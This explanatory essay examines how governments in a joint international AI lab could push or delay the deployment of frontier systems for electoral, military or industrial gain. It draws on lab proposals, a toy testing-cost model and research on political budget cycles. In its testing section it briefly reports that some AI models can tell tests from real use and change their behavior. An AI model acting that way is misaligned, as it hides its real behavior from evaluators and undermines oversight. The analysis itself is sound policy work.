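# How Member Governments Could Capture the Timing of AI Deployment at a Joint International Lab

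## What is a joint AI lab, and who would decide when it deploys a system?

A joint AI lab is an organization that several governments fund and oversee to develop advanced AI together. The idea draws on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states has run together since 1954, and on other shared ventures such as the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite operator Intelsat. No joint lab has yet released a frontier system, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. But seven European states launched a joint research lab on 2 December 2026, and several groups of researchers have published designs for larger ones. The designs differ on who decides when a finished system goes into use, and on how far one government could move that date to suit itself. Because joint labs have no track record of releasing such systems, most of the evidence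 comes from policies that governments time for elections, from international organizations, and from older technologies that governments launched early or held back.

The most common reason for countries to develop AI jointly is to share the cost. Training a large model is a single large expense, and it is the same whether a country has five million users or fifty million. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, roughly projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. It also estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity is under US control, 15% is under Chinese control and 5% is in the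 EU. The memo argues that unless mid-sized countries build something together, they can either depend on American or Chinese systems or go without and fall behind.

Others want a joint lab for the sake of control. The clearest example is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note argues that a coalition of democracies would be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a single country with the same technology, and that a coalition with no serious rival could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

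These two reasons already favor different release dates, because countries trying to catch up have reason to hurry, while a coalition worried about losing control has reason to wait when test results look bad.

### The forms of deployment

A lab can deploy an AI system, meaning put it to use, in several ways. Internal use means that the lab or its member governments run the system for their own purposes, perhaps in a ministry, an intelligence agency or the lab's own research, and the public may never hear of it. Staged access means that outsiders use the system on the lab's terms. The lab can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, or it can license the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to companies it trusts. Releasing open weights means publishing those numbers, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. The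 lab cannot recall published weights, though it can shut down a hosted service within a day.

A single system can have several release dates, and a government may care about only one of them. A defense ministry, for example, might want internal use in March and not mind if everyone else waits until the following year.

The form of release can also depend on how dangerous the model is. In *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) proposed that their lab begin by publishing its models openly, so that small firms could build on them without paying for the research. If a model was too risky to publish, the lab would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and sell only the models' answers, through its own product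 team. They thought these sales might bring in more money than the lab's programs need, and that members could share the surplus. The form of release therefore determines who gets paid as well as who gets access, which gives finance ministries a stake in what might otherwise look like a safety question.

### Who would decide in the four proposals

The earliest of the four main designs is an exclusive lab under a global treaty, which is now mostly of historical interest. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that signatory states let one highly secure facility train advanced AI and ban such training everywhere else. The European blueprint, the Oxford Martin memo and the Forethought note followed between 2025 and January 2026. All four are proposals, and they differ most in how precisely they assign deployment authority, the formal right to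 decide whether and when a system goes into use.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides on deployment | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs the treaty | No named body; outputs must pass a safety check before release | Who runs the check and who votes |
| CERN for AI, Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and associated states, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | A board of government representatives approves significant releases; an expert board advises | Exact thresholds, which the founders would negotiate |
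| Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized AI economies, or "bridge powers" | The founding members choose the form of release | Who sets the date, and by what vote |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | The US and eight allies as founders; others may buy in | Member governments, by a weighted supermajority | What counts as deploying |

MAGIC is the strictest proposal on timing but has the least detailed process for deciding it. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the lab to build models as safely as possible instead of as soon as possible, and to stop work if it could not prove a model safe. General-purpose systems would come only once the lab's earlier ones were deemed sufficiently safe, but they did not specify who would make that judgment. They were concerned with whether humanity should build such systems at all outside a controlled setting, not with disputes among members over a few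 months' difference in a release date.

The CERN for AI plan is much more explicit. Its top body, the Member Representative Board, would have one political representative for each country and possibly an extra seat for the European Commission to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a board of scientists or industry leaders. They reasoned that AI is becoming political anyway and that a neutral-looking board would only invite hidden influence. A separate Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts, outside the authority of the lab's executive director, would make recommendations on releases and audit the lab's safety rules.

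The blueprint describes the expert board's role in two ways. In one passage, member governments approve decisions that the board has proposed. Elsewhere, the experts offer advisory recommendations. If governments can only approve or refuse the board's proposals, a member that wants an earlier release has no formal way to bring it forward, although a reluctant member could still delay it. If the experts merely advise, governments can move the date in either direction. Even if they can only approve or refuse proposals, governments keep some leverage because their political board appoints the expert board's initial members and can replace the executive director.

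Abecassis and colleagues left more to the founders. Their notes list the options (licensing, a central service that members can access, open release, or some mixture) and assume licensing only for illustration. Members might choose a deployment strategy based on use cases, sovereignty and economic efficiency, and they are likely to disagree on all three. Abecassis and colleagues also call for rapid decisions and an appointed leadership with the freedom to run the lab, because slow consensus has hampered earlier international projects. The founders would still have to decide whether that leadership or the governments above it would set release dates.

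Only the Forethought note treats the deployment date as a separate decision. The plain-English draft treaty in its appendix distinguishes major decisions from ordinary ones, and lists "When to deploy a model" and when to release a model's weights as two different major decisions. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Each country's votes would depend on its financial stake, of which the United States would have the largest, and major decisions would need a supermajority.

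Forethought also proposes technical controls to back the formal right. The lab would encrypt its weights and distribute the parts among the founding members, if that proves technically feasible, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that can shut down the data centers. These controls would make it difficult for a government that lost a vote on deployment to run the model anyway. The draft doesn't define "deploy", so a member could argue that giving a model to its own officials, or using it to speed up the lab's research, is not deployment. Forethought describes the draft as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. It is still the most useful of the four for thinking about timing, because its proposal is definite enough for governments to fight over.

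### The European Future AI Initiative

The lab that governments have launched is much smaller than any of these designs. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), an open, non-profit research lab with public and private backers. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it together with the European Commission. The first phase is to provide more than €1 billion. Founding private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years, which appears to be most of the opening sum. The lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

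The participating countries also plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. Supplying that many hours would take about 11,400 of them running day and night all year, a little under half the number in Jupiter, the German supercomputer that Abecassis and colleagues count among Europe's main public machines. Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that a full CERN for AI would need €30 billion to €35 billion in funding in its first three years.

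EFAI's purpose fits its size. The Élysée announcement describes research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power and engineering for university labs. EFAI is meant to explore approaches beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, while keeping talented researchers in Europe and giving rise to new companies. Such a lab might publish papers and experimental models for years before it has anything a government would want to unveil before an election. It might also reach that point sooner than one would expect from its budget, if one of its speculative projects succeeds.

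The founders have committed EFAI to being open and based on open science, which favors publication over withholding. That principle does not settle whether a particular model's weights should be released, how much testing must come first, or who may ask for a delay. The companies supplying so much of the cash may also have views on these questions. The natural place to answer them is the founding statutes of the lab's legal body, which is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a form that EU law provides for joint projects of several member states. At the launch, the EDIC still needed approval, and the Commission promised to fast-track the process. As of early December 2026, the founders had yet to establish it.

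### Why the date matters

More time before release generally means less risk because testers can find more faults. Forethought's draft treaty defines a model as safe only if it has been extensively tested to minimize the chance that people lose control of it, and only if it cannot help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, such as one using a new biological weapon. The CERN for AI plan would tie such checks to capability. For example, a model that crossed a set level of skill in synthetic biology might need additional monitoring and tighter protection against theft before release. If a member persuades the others to skip a month of this work, every country where the system runs shares the added risk, including countries that had no vote.

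Testing in the lab has limits, though. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a remark by the head of the AI company Anthropic that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. If that is right, the tenth month of private testing probably adds less safety than the first, and a cautious release to a limited group may reveal more than further waiting would. This is partly why staged access is attractive, and it means that a government asking for an earlier date can sometimes have a reasonable safety argument.

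Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. Hospitals, companies and public offices go without a tool they could be using, and the lab may lose its lead. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that openly available models trail the best closed ones by between three months, for certain capabilities, and more than six. If a joint lab held back a frontier model for half a year, a similar model might already be freely available by the time the lab released its own.

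How much a lab loses by delaying deployment depends heavily on whether it has competitors. EFAI will have them, and so would the labs in the two other 2025 designs. MAGIC would have none, since its treaty would forbid them. Forethought's members would likewise promise to do no frontier training outside the project, and the note suggests that being able to pause even for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A lab with a monopoly loses less by waiting, but control over its deployment date also matters more, because a country that disliked the lab's timing would have no comparable system to turn to.

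For most systems, a reasonable person could defend any of a range of deployment dates. A government that prefers an early or late date in that range for private reasons will therefore have little trouble justifying it publicly.

### Capture, push and block

A member captures a shared decision when it uses its decision right for private ends and undermines the lab's agreed purpose. It can push, by forcing a release earlier than that purpose warrants, or block, by holding a release later than that purpose warrants. A government that interprets the test results differently from its partners and votes accordingly is using its vote as the lab's founders intended, not capturing the decision, though outsiders will often struggle to tell the difference. Capture can also happen without a vote, because a member that pays a large share of the budget, hosts the data centers or can credibly threaten to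 leave has informal influence and may be able to shift a release date before anyone puts it on an agenda.

Four motives could lead a government to try to hasten or block a deployment. The electoral motive is to have visible good news in the months before a national vote. The economic motive is to raise national income, whether through license fees or through home companies that are ready to build on the model before their rivals. The military motive is to gain an advantage over other states, and it can lead a government to demand early use by its own forces and a long wait for everyone else. The protective motive is to shield a domestic industry or group of workers that the new system would undercut, and it mostly leads to blocking. Some of these motives come with the benefits that make membership attractive. Abecassis and colleagues promise members higher productivity and stronger military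 capabilities, and Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with too much say over the lab's program funding might favor projects that help their own industries. Governments would have the same incentive to influence a release date.

Joint ownership arguably offers some protection, at least against blocking. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to share its technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different strategic interests would find it hard to sustain a blanket refusal. That seems plausible where the other members can outvote a holdout, but where one member's consent is necessary, their different interests make a refusal more likely.

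## How could one government gain by moving the date?

A simple model shows how small a private stake can be and still lead a government to prefer a date that is bad for the group. Its numbers are invented, so only the pattern of the results matters.

Suppose a joint lab has built a system and is testing it. If the lab released it at once, the chance of a serious accident would be p0. Each month of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so after t months the chance is p0·e^(-kt), where k measures how quickly testing lowers risk. An accident would cost the members L in total. Each month of waiting costs them b, in lost income, missing services and a shrinking lead. The expected cost of releasing after t months is then

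p0·e^(-kt)·L + b·t

The members should keep testing until one more month would save less in expected accident costs than it adds in delay. That point is

t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/b)

If k·p0·L is smaller than b, even the first month of testing is not worthwhile, and they should release immediately. Software engineers have had a rule of the same form since about 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe the original version by Goel and Okumoto, which weighs the extra expense of fixing faults after release against the cost of more testing.

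Let p0 be 20%, k be 0.2, L be 1,000 units and b be 10, so that an accident does as much harm as a hundred months of delay. The first month of testing cuts the expected loss from an accident from 200 units to about 164, and this reduction of 36 units far exceeds the 10 lost to delay. The seventh month cuts it by about 11 units and the eighth by only 9, so the best date for the group is after about 6.9 months of testing, when the risk has fallen to 5%.

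Releasing at month 6 instead would leave the group less than one unit worse off, so a member that moved the release a few weeks from that date for its own reasons would do little harm.

### An election at month 3

Suppose one member country holds an election in month 3, and its government wants to launch the system before the vote. Releasing it then raises the risk to about 11% and leaves the group about 20 units worse off than waiting for the best date. A member that has a tenth of all gains and losses loses only about 2 of those units. If its government values a pre-election launch at more than 2 units, it will prefer month 3, and its partners will bear the other 18.

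A country running the lab alone would need an electoral gain of the full 20 units, a member with half the costs would need about 10, and one of twenty equal members would need only 1. Adding members therefore gives each government less reason to avoid moving the date, although it also adds partners who can object.

Even these thresholds probably overstate how restrained governments would be. In the model, a government and its country are the same, but ministers who win re-election keep the whole benefit, while their citizens bear most of the country's share of the risk. A governing party that cared only about staying in office would push to move the date for any gain, however small.

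### Rivals abroad and industries at home

A military or commercial rival outside the lab could give the same member another reason to move the date. The member's share of the loss from waiting is normally 1 unit a month. If the rivalry triples that to 3, its best date falls to about 1.4 months, when the risk is still 15%.

If release would instead cost its home industry 0.5 units a month, each month of delay costs the member only 0.5 overall, and its best date moves back to about 10.4 months. Should the industry's loss exceed 1 unit a month, waiting becomes profitable and the member never wants release. (Why governments side with threatened industries in the first place is a separate question.)

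| The member's situation | Date it prefers | Risk at release | Its gain over month 6.9 | Cost to the other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private stake | 6.9 months | 5% | none | none |
| Election at month 3, worth 5 units to it | 3 months | 11% | 3 units | 18 units |
| Rivalry triples its waiting cost | 1.4 months | 15% | 6.5 units | 41 units |
| Release costs its industry 0.5 a month | 10.4 months | 2.5% | 0.8 units | 9 units |

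A push does more damage than a block of the same length, because the early months of testing remove the most risk. But the damage from a push is limited, since even releasing with no testing would leave the group only about 81 units worse off than releasing on the best date. A block does more damage than that once it has delayed release by about 13 months.

People close to the industry describe strong pressure like that in the rivalry case. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. For a member that believed this estimate, the five and a half months between its own best date and the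 group's could be most of the lead.

War might have the same effect. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that conflicts short of a great-power war make delay a greater disadvantage and favor hasty deployment, though it acknowledges that governments at war may also become more careful about using AI where a failure would be disastrous.

### Why the other members pay

A member may want a different date when it has a stake that its partners do not share. A small share of the costs does not have this effect by itself. If a member bears a tenth of the accident losses and a tenth of the waiting costs, the two tenths cancel in the formula, and its best date is 6.9 months, like everyone else's. If it also has a private stake, it sets the whole of its private gain against only a tenth of the harm.

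The group could instead count the member's private stake in full, as a loss to the group. Counting a stake in rivalry would raise the group's waiting cost from 10 units a month to 12 and move the best joint date from 6.9 months to 6.0. Counting the industry's losses would move it to 7.2 months. Genuine national concerns of this size justify moving the date by a few weeks, but a member acting for itself would ask to move it by several months.

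Economists call this the problem of external costs. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the spread of a new technology while society is still learning about its dangers. It finds that the best path of adoption is gradual, and that firms do not follow it when they bear only part of the damage. Voters can have similar incentives. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) notes that voters may favor spending aimed at their own area partly because they get the whole benefit and pay only part of the tax.

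*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a harsher version of this problem, in which two rivals decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hit both of them, whoever caused it, so a player's loss from it is the same whether that player goes first or second. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares the two options, and making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. Each player also counts only its own loss, which is half the total, so both deploy earlier than a planner acting for the pair would. Tan suggests making the deployer liable for damage and sharing the winner's prize. In the joint lab, a government that had to compensate its partners for their added losses would need an electoral gain of about 20 units, instead of 2, to benefit from moving the date.

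Tan's result depends on a race that is already under way and in which second place is worth almost nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) starts from different assumptions and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If a state fears catastrophe more than losing to its rival, and thinks the risk is high enough, pausing can be its best response even with a rival. In our invented example, if the member with the rival doubled its estimate of how much an accident would harm it, its best date would move later, from 1.4 months to 4.9.

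The members' calculation leaves out everyone in countries outside the lab. If an accident would do as much harm to them as to the members, and they gained nothing from an earlier release, the best date for the world would be about 10.4 months. The member with the threatened industry wanted that same date, so a government could block release for selfish reasons and still bring the date closer to the world's best date.

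### Does testing lower the risk steadily?

The model's weakest assumption is probably that risk falls smoothly. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, which is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, compared with about 18% in the invented example. The comparison is loose because Gan models research during the approach to very advanced AI rather than the testing of one finished system.

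With the slower rate in the formula, the best date moves only slightly, from 6.9 months to 6.3, but the risk at release more than doubles, to about 12%. The election-time release now leaves the group only about 5 units worse off, because the months of testing it skips would have achieved less. The member bears a tenth of that, or half a unit. When safety work is unproductive, pushing for an early release is therefore easier to justify and does less additional harm, although the system is more dangerous on any date.

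Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found a similar pattern in a model that weighs the interests of people alive today. Very fast safety progress favors an earlier launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. With the invented numbers, the optimal wait is longest, at about 7.4 months, when k is about 0.14. If k falls to 0.05, the members should not wait at all.

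Experts disagree widely about how quickly delay reduces risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, replied that making the risk very small would take many years (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

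The shape of the fall matters as well as its speed. Bostrom expects safety gains to come quickly in the first weeks or months after researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow. If so, the group might have most of the benefit by month 3. In some software projects, however, fault discoveries start slowly, speed up and then level off. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe work by Ohba, who found that this happens because faults can depend on one another. If faults followed Ohba's curve but took the same five months to find on average, the group's best date would be about 8.2 months, and it would lose about 48 extra units by releasing at month 3, instead of 20.

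The partners also can't count on a test to expose a premature release. Bostrom models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its underlying risk, and finds that such tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the election example, the system would have a 95% chance of passing one such test at the group's best date and an 89% chance at month 3. The government pushing for release could point to a pass in either case. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so extra months of testing may not reveal much about them.

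Delaying public release can even add danger if the lab is already running the system internally, because the lab remains exposed to whatever the system might do. Gan separates this continuing danger from the danger of moving to a more capable model, and shows that a pause helps only if the knowledge gained outweighs the added exposure. The harm from delay may also vary. Gould and Bostock estimated that making developers wait 60 days before using each new model in their own research would delay superintelligence by 126 days. A member that cared about the lab's next system would then have a stronger reason to push for internal use than for public release.

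### Would an early release win votes?

An accident between release and polling day could ruin the government that pushed for the launch. Suppose such an accident carries a penalty of 20 units for that government, and half of all accidents would happen before the vote. If the overall risk of an accident is 11%, the expected penalty is 1.1 units, which raises the electoral gain needed to make pushing worthwhile from about 2 units to about 3. But the penalty also gives the government a reason to launch close to the vote, when little time remains for an accident to happen.

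Voters sometimes react sharply to technological accidents, even ones their own government did not cause. On 15 March 2011, days after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to close and announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power. Later that month her party, the CDU, lost control of the state of Baden-Württemberg, where it had led every government since 1953 (World Nuclear News, *Greens take reins in German state*). The CDU's leader in the state had supported nuclear power. An election-day survey suggested that 87,000 of the party's voters had switched to the Greens, according to the Warsaw research center OSW (2011).

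The sudden reactor closures may have made things worse. World Nuclear News cited a German press report that voters apparently saw them as "blatant electioneering". The Christian Science Monitor's *How Germany's Greens rose from radical fringe to ruling power* noted that an unpopular railway project in Stuttgart also helped the Greens, so the effect of the closures is hard to isolate. But the case suggests that a conspicuously timed decision can backfire.

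Voters may reward a government more for a launch than for patient testing. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, but they found that voters in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 rewarded the governing party for disaster relief and not for preparedness. Testing is like preparedness because nobody sees the accident it prevents, whereas a launch is visible and the government can claim credit for it immediately.

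The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a later study, from 2022, reports more public support for preparedness than people had assumed. It also reports that legislators typically believe voters prefer relief. That belief may affect the timing of a release more than voters' actual preferences do, since a minister who wrongly expects a launch to be popular will push just as hard as one who is right.

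The public might also dislike the new system, in which case a government would want to delay its release until after the election. If the election were at month 9, the group would lose about 4 units by waiting until then. The member would bear only 0.4 units of that loss, so even a slight fear of losing votes would make the delay worthwhile for it.

### Can the lab take the system back?

The model fixes the loss from an accident at 1,000 units, but a lab that can withdraw a system quickly may be able to limit the damage. If withdrawal halved the loss, the best date for the group would be earlier, at about 3.5 months, and releasing at month 3 would leave the group only about 0.2 units worse off than releasing on the best date. If withdrawal prevented three quarters of the loss, the group would do best to release at once.

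The election-time launch could thus be almost harmless if the lab offers the model as a hosted service, but releasing open weights could be a serious mistake because the lab can't take them back. A government that wants good news before a vote might be satisfied with the hosted version, and its partners would have much less reason to object.

Some harms last after a shutdown, however, and users may come to depend on a system the lab wants to withdraw. Gans (2024) argues that societies should try to make AI adoption more reversible, perhaps by reforming institutions and infrastructure. At a joint lab, someone must also be willing to order the shutdown, and a government that had pushed for a launch before election day would have a strong reason to resist one until the votes were in.

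## Do governments time their decisions for elections?

A government that would gain from a pre-election launch may still not push for one, perhaps because it doubts that voters would be impressed. Economists have tested for about fifty years whether governments time other decisions for elections. They have looked for political business cycles, in which governments steer the economy or policy to look good at election time, and political budget cycles, the same pattern in public spending, taxes and deficits. Their evidence suggests that many governments spend somewhat more before a vote, but that the average effect is small and selective publication has inflated estimates of it.

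### Why voters might reward bad timing

According to Dubois's review of this research, Åkerman showed in 1947 that short American economic cycles between 1830 and 1945 followed the four-year presidential calendar, but he offered no precise reason for it. William Nordhaus supplied one in 1975. Nordhaus (1989) later wrote that the idea starts from the obvious facts that voters care about the economy and politicians care about power.

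When a government stimulates the economy, unemployment falls fairly soon and inflation rises later. A government can therefore stimulate the economy before an election, so that unemployment is low when people vote, and bring inflation back down with a recession early in its next term. If voters have short memories, they reward the government for the boom and have forgotten the recession by the next one.

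Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, raised two objections to this account. Employers and unions know when elections are due, so they should expect the inflation and build it into wages, which would cancel the boom. And even if a government could improve the economy before a vote, rational voters would have no reason to expect it to govern better next term. Rogoff and Sibert therefore built a model in which voters are rational and governments distort policy anyway.

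In their model, a government must provide a fixed set of public services that cost G, and

G = ε + τ + Δ

Here ε is the government's competence, meaning the money it saves by running things well, τ is an ordinary tax bill, and Δ is what it raises by printing money, which does extra damage through inflation. An honest government would set Δ to zero. Voters want to know how competent the government is when they choose who governs next, because competence lasts for a while. But they see only the tax bill before they vote, and find out about competence after the election.

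Suppose, using invented numbers, that the services cost 100 and the government's competence is worth 10, so it needs to raise 90. If it raises 87 in taxes and prints the other 3, it looks like a government with a competence of 13. Voters know about this temptation and allow for it. But once they expect low taxes, a government that asks for the full 90 looks less competent than it is, so it keeps taxes low too. Voters then judge its competence correctly, but the country still suffers the extra inflation.

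In this model, governments of middling competence cheat most. The least competent don't cheat at all, because voters will recognize them anyway. If voters could observe competence directly before the election, no government would have a reason to cheat.

In 1990, Rogoff extended the argument to spending. In his version, governments favor spending that voters notice at once over long-term investments whose benefits are harder to see (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026, *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*).

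Shi and Svensson (2006), in *Political budget cycles*, emphasize differences among voters more. Some voters see better public services but can't tell whether they come from the government's competence or from extra borrowing. Informed voters see the borrowing and aren't impressed by it, so the more of them there are, the less a government gains by borrowing before an election. The model, which they first set out in a 2002 working paper, also predicts larger cycles where holding office is more lucrative.

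An early AI launch has the same timing as Nordhaus's boom, with the good news before the vote and any harm probably after it. But voters would find it harder to learn from experience. Inflation eventually follows every boom of this kind, while a system released with an 11% risk of a serious accident usually won't cause one, and voters may never find out about the risk.

The signaling explanation fits AI deployment less well. In Rogoff and Sibert's model, voters can infer a government's competence from their tax bill because they understand how the two are related, but voters can learn little from a release date about how much testing the lab skipped. A joint launch is also a poor signal of any one government's ability because every member can claim credit for it, though the host country could claim more than the rest.

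Shi and Svensson's mechanism probably fits the lab most closely. The launch corresponds to the improved service that everyone notices, and the skipped months of testing correspond to the hidden debt. Few voters can judge a safety evaluation, even if the lab publishes it, but the partner governments can because they have seen the same test results. By objecting publicly, they could inform voters in the country holding the election.

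In the model in *Uninformed voters with (im)precise expectations* (2024), a large number of uninformed voters produces a budget cycle only when those voters are also fairly unsure how competent to expect their government to be. Most people are that unsure about how well their government could oversee an AI lab. But the model also produces cycles when few voters are uninformed and their expectations are firm, so an informed electorate isn't complete protection.

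### How large is the effect?

Early tests looked for swings in the American economy around elections and often failed to find them. *The Price of Popularity* (Golden and Poterba, 1980) cast substantial doubt on the theory. Researchers then turned to policies, which governments control more directly than they control unemployment. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* reports strong evidence of modern cycles in policy, even where the evidence of cycles in the economy is weak or absent. The evidence on policies is more relevant to a launch date, which is itself a policy choice.

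Shi and Svensson found that government deficits grew by almost 1% of GDP on average in election years, and by more in developing countries. Their data covered 85 countries from 1975 to 1995, according to *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies* (de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu, 2023). Other studies found a much smaller effect or none, and two teams have since tried to settle the disagreement with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

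Philips (2016) pooled 1,198 estimates from 88 peer-reviewed articles. To compare results in different units, Philips converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely elections and budgets move together after allowing for the other influences in a study. The average was about 0.05 for spending, -0.05 for revenue and -0.11 for the budget balance. By a common rule of thumb, a correlation of less than 0.10 in either direction is small. Squaring the averages shows that elections account for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in spending that other factors leave unexplained, and just over 1% of the unexplained variation in the budget balance.

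Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, pooled 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation, although this bias has shrunk over 25 years.

The two teams disagree partly because they pooled different studies. Philips accepted only peer-reviewed articles published from 2000 to 2015, but included research on single countries and on local government. Some of the strongest effects were in grants from one level of government to another, which rose before elections in Portugal, Italy and the United Kingdom. Cazals and Mandon's *Political Budget Cycles* (2015), an earlier version of the other meta-analysis, included unpublished papers, but only studies of national budgets that compared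 at least two countries. It therefore left out many of the settings where a government can most easily direct money at particular voters.

The teams also disagreed about how much of the effect remains after correcting for publication bias. If journals prefer striking results, small studies get published when they happen to find a large effect but not when they find none, which makes the published average too high. Philips found signs of this bias but still found a small effect after correcting for it, while Mandon and Cazals found little left. Mandon and Cazals had also changed their conclusion since 2015, when they concluded from 58 studies that leaders do manipulate budgets but that scholars significantly exaggerate how much. An effect this close to zero can appear or disappear depending on which studies are included.

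The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds. De Haan and colleagues read both meta-analyses as evidence of effects that are statistically significant but economically small. The average effect would also be small if some governments manipulated their budgets a good deal and others hardly at all, and both teams found that political conditions affect the size of the cycle.

### Which governments do it, and when?

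Brender and Drazen argued in *Where Does the Political Budget Cycle Really Come From?* that the political budget cycle is driven by new democracies, where voters have little experience of elections, and disappears in established ones. This may not mean a lower risk for a joint lab run mostly by established democracies, because their voters have learned to be skeptical about budgets but have not yet had the chance to learn the same about AI launches.

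Established democracies may also time their budgets for elections. *Ignorance isn't bliss* (Janku and Libich, 2018) ranks 34 rich countries by how well informed their voters are, using measures such as media independence and students' test scores. It reports that deficits in the middle group, which includes France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, rose by 0.5% to 0.8% of GDP in election years between 1995 and 2008. The effect in these countries vanished after the financial crisis.

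De Haan and colleagues studied 104 emerging and developing economies from 1993 to 2022. Deficits before interest payments rose by 0.6 percentage points of GDP around elections, and public wages were especially likely to rise. Democracies and non-democracies behaved alike. Governments did not reverse the rise in deficits afterwards, so debts built up from one election to the next. These findings matter for MAGIC because it would be open to any state.

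The best recent evidence for Europe comes from Afonso and colleagues, who used quarterly data on the 27 current EU countries from 2000 to 2024. They compared the election quarter and the three quarters before it with other periods in the same country, controlling for growth, unemployment, debt and shocks common to all countries. Primary spending, which excludes interest on debt, grew by an extra 0.49 percentage points of GDP in the run-up to a vote. They found no general effect on revenue and no clear sign that the effect on spending had weakened since the financial crisis.

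They also varied the length of the pre-election window, the months before a vote when a government gains most from visible good news. The extra growth in spending was 0.53 points when the window covered only the election quarter and the two before it, 0.49 points over four quarters and 0.38 points over six. Public investment and some other spending showed an effect even in the six-quarter window. The researchers interpret this as a sign that governments plan these items up to 18 months ahead. That is plausible, since roads and buildings take time, but an increase in the last few months alone would also raise the 18-month average, so the timing of the increase is less certain than the increase itself.

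Spending rose measurably before regular elections but not when a government fell early or called a snap vote, probably because ministers then had no time to rewrite the budget.

Several restraints seem to reduce the effect. The table shows estimates of the extra growth in primary spending before a vote, in percentage points of GDP, from three separate comparisons by Afonso and colleagues.

| Restraint | Without it | With it |
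|---|---|---|
| EU membership, which brings limits on debt and deficits | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Average public debt above 90% of GDP | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Coalition government | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The difference for EU membership is statistically the strongest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiscal rules. The only countries in the sample that spent time outside the EU joined in 2004 or later, and most were young democracies at the time. Some of the drop may therefore reflect voters and institutions gaining experience, as Brender and Drazen would predict.

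Other research suggests that rules and outside supervision help. De Haan and colleagues found smaller election effects where fiscal rules were strong or a country was in an IMF program. They cite work by Ebeke and Ölçer on low-income countries, in which an IMF program cut the election-year jump in government consumption by almost two thirds. But governments that cannot use one method may turn to another. Afonso and colleagues describe a study by Villavicencio and Oriola, which found that EU rules restrain election spending but may encourage governments to cut taxes instead. At a joint lab, a rule that fixed the public release date might similarly encourage a government to seek an early demonstration, or early access for its own public services.

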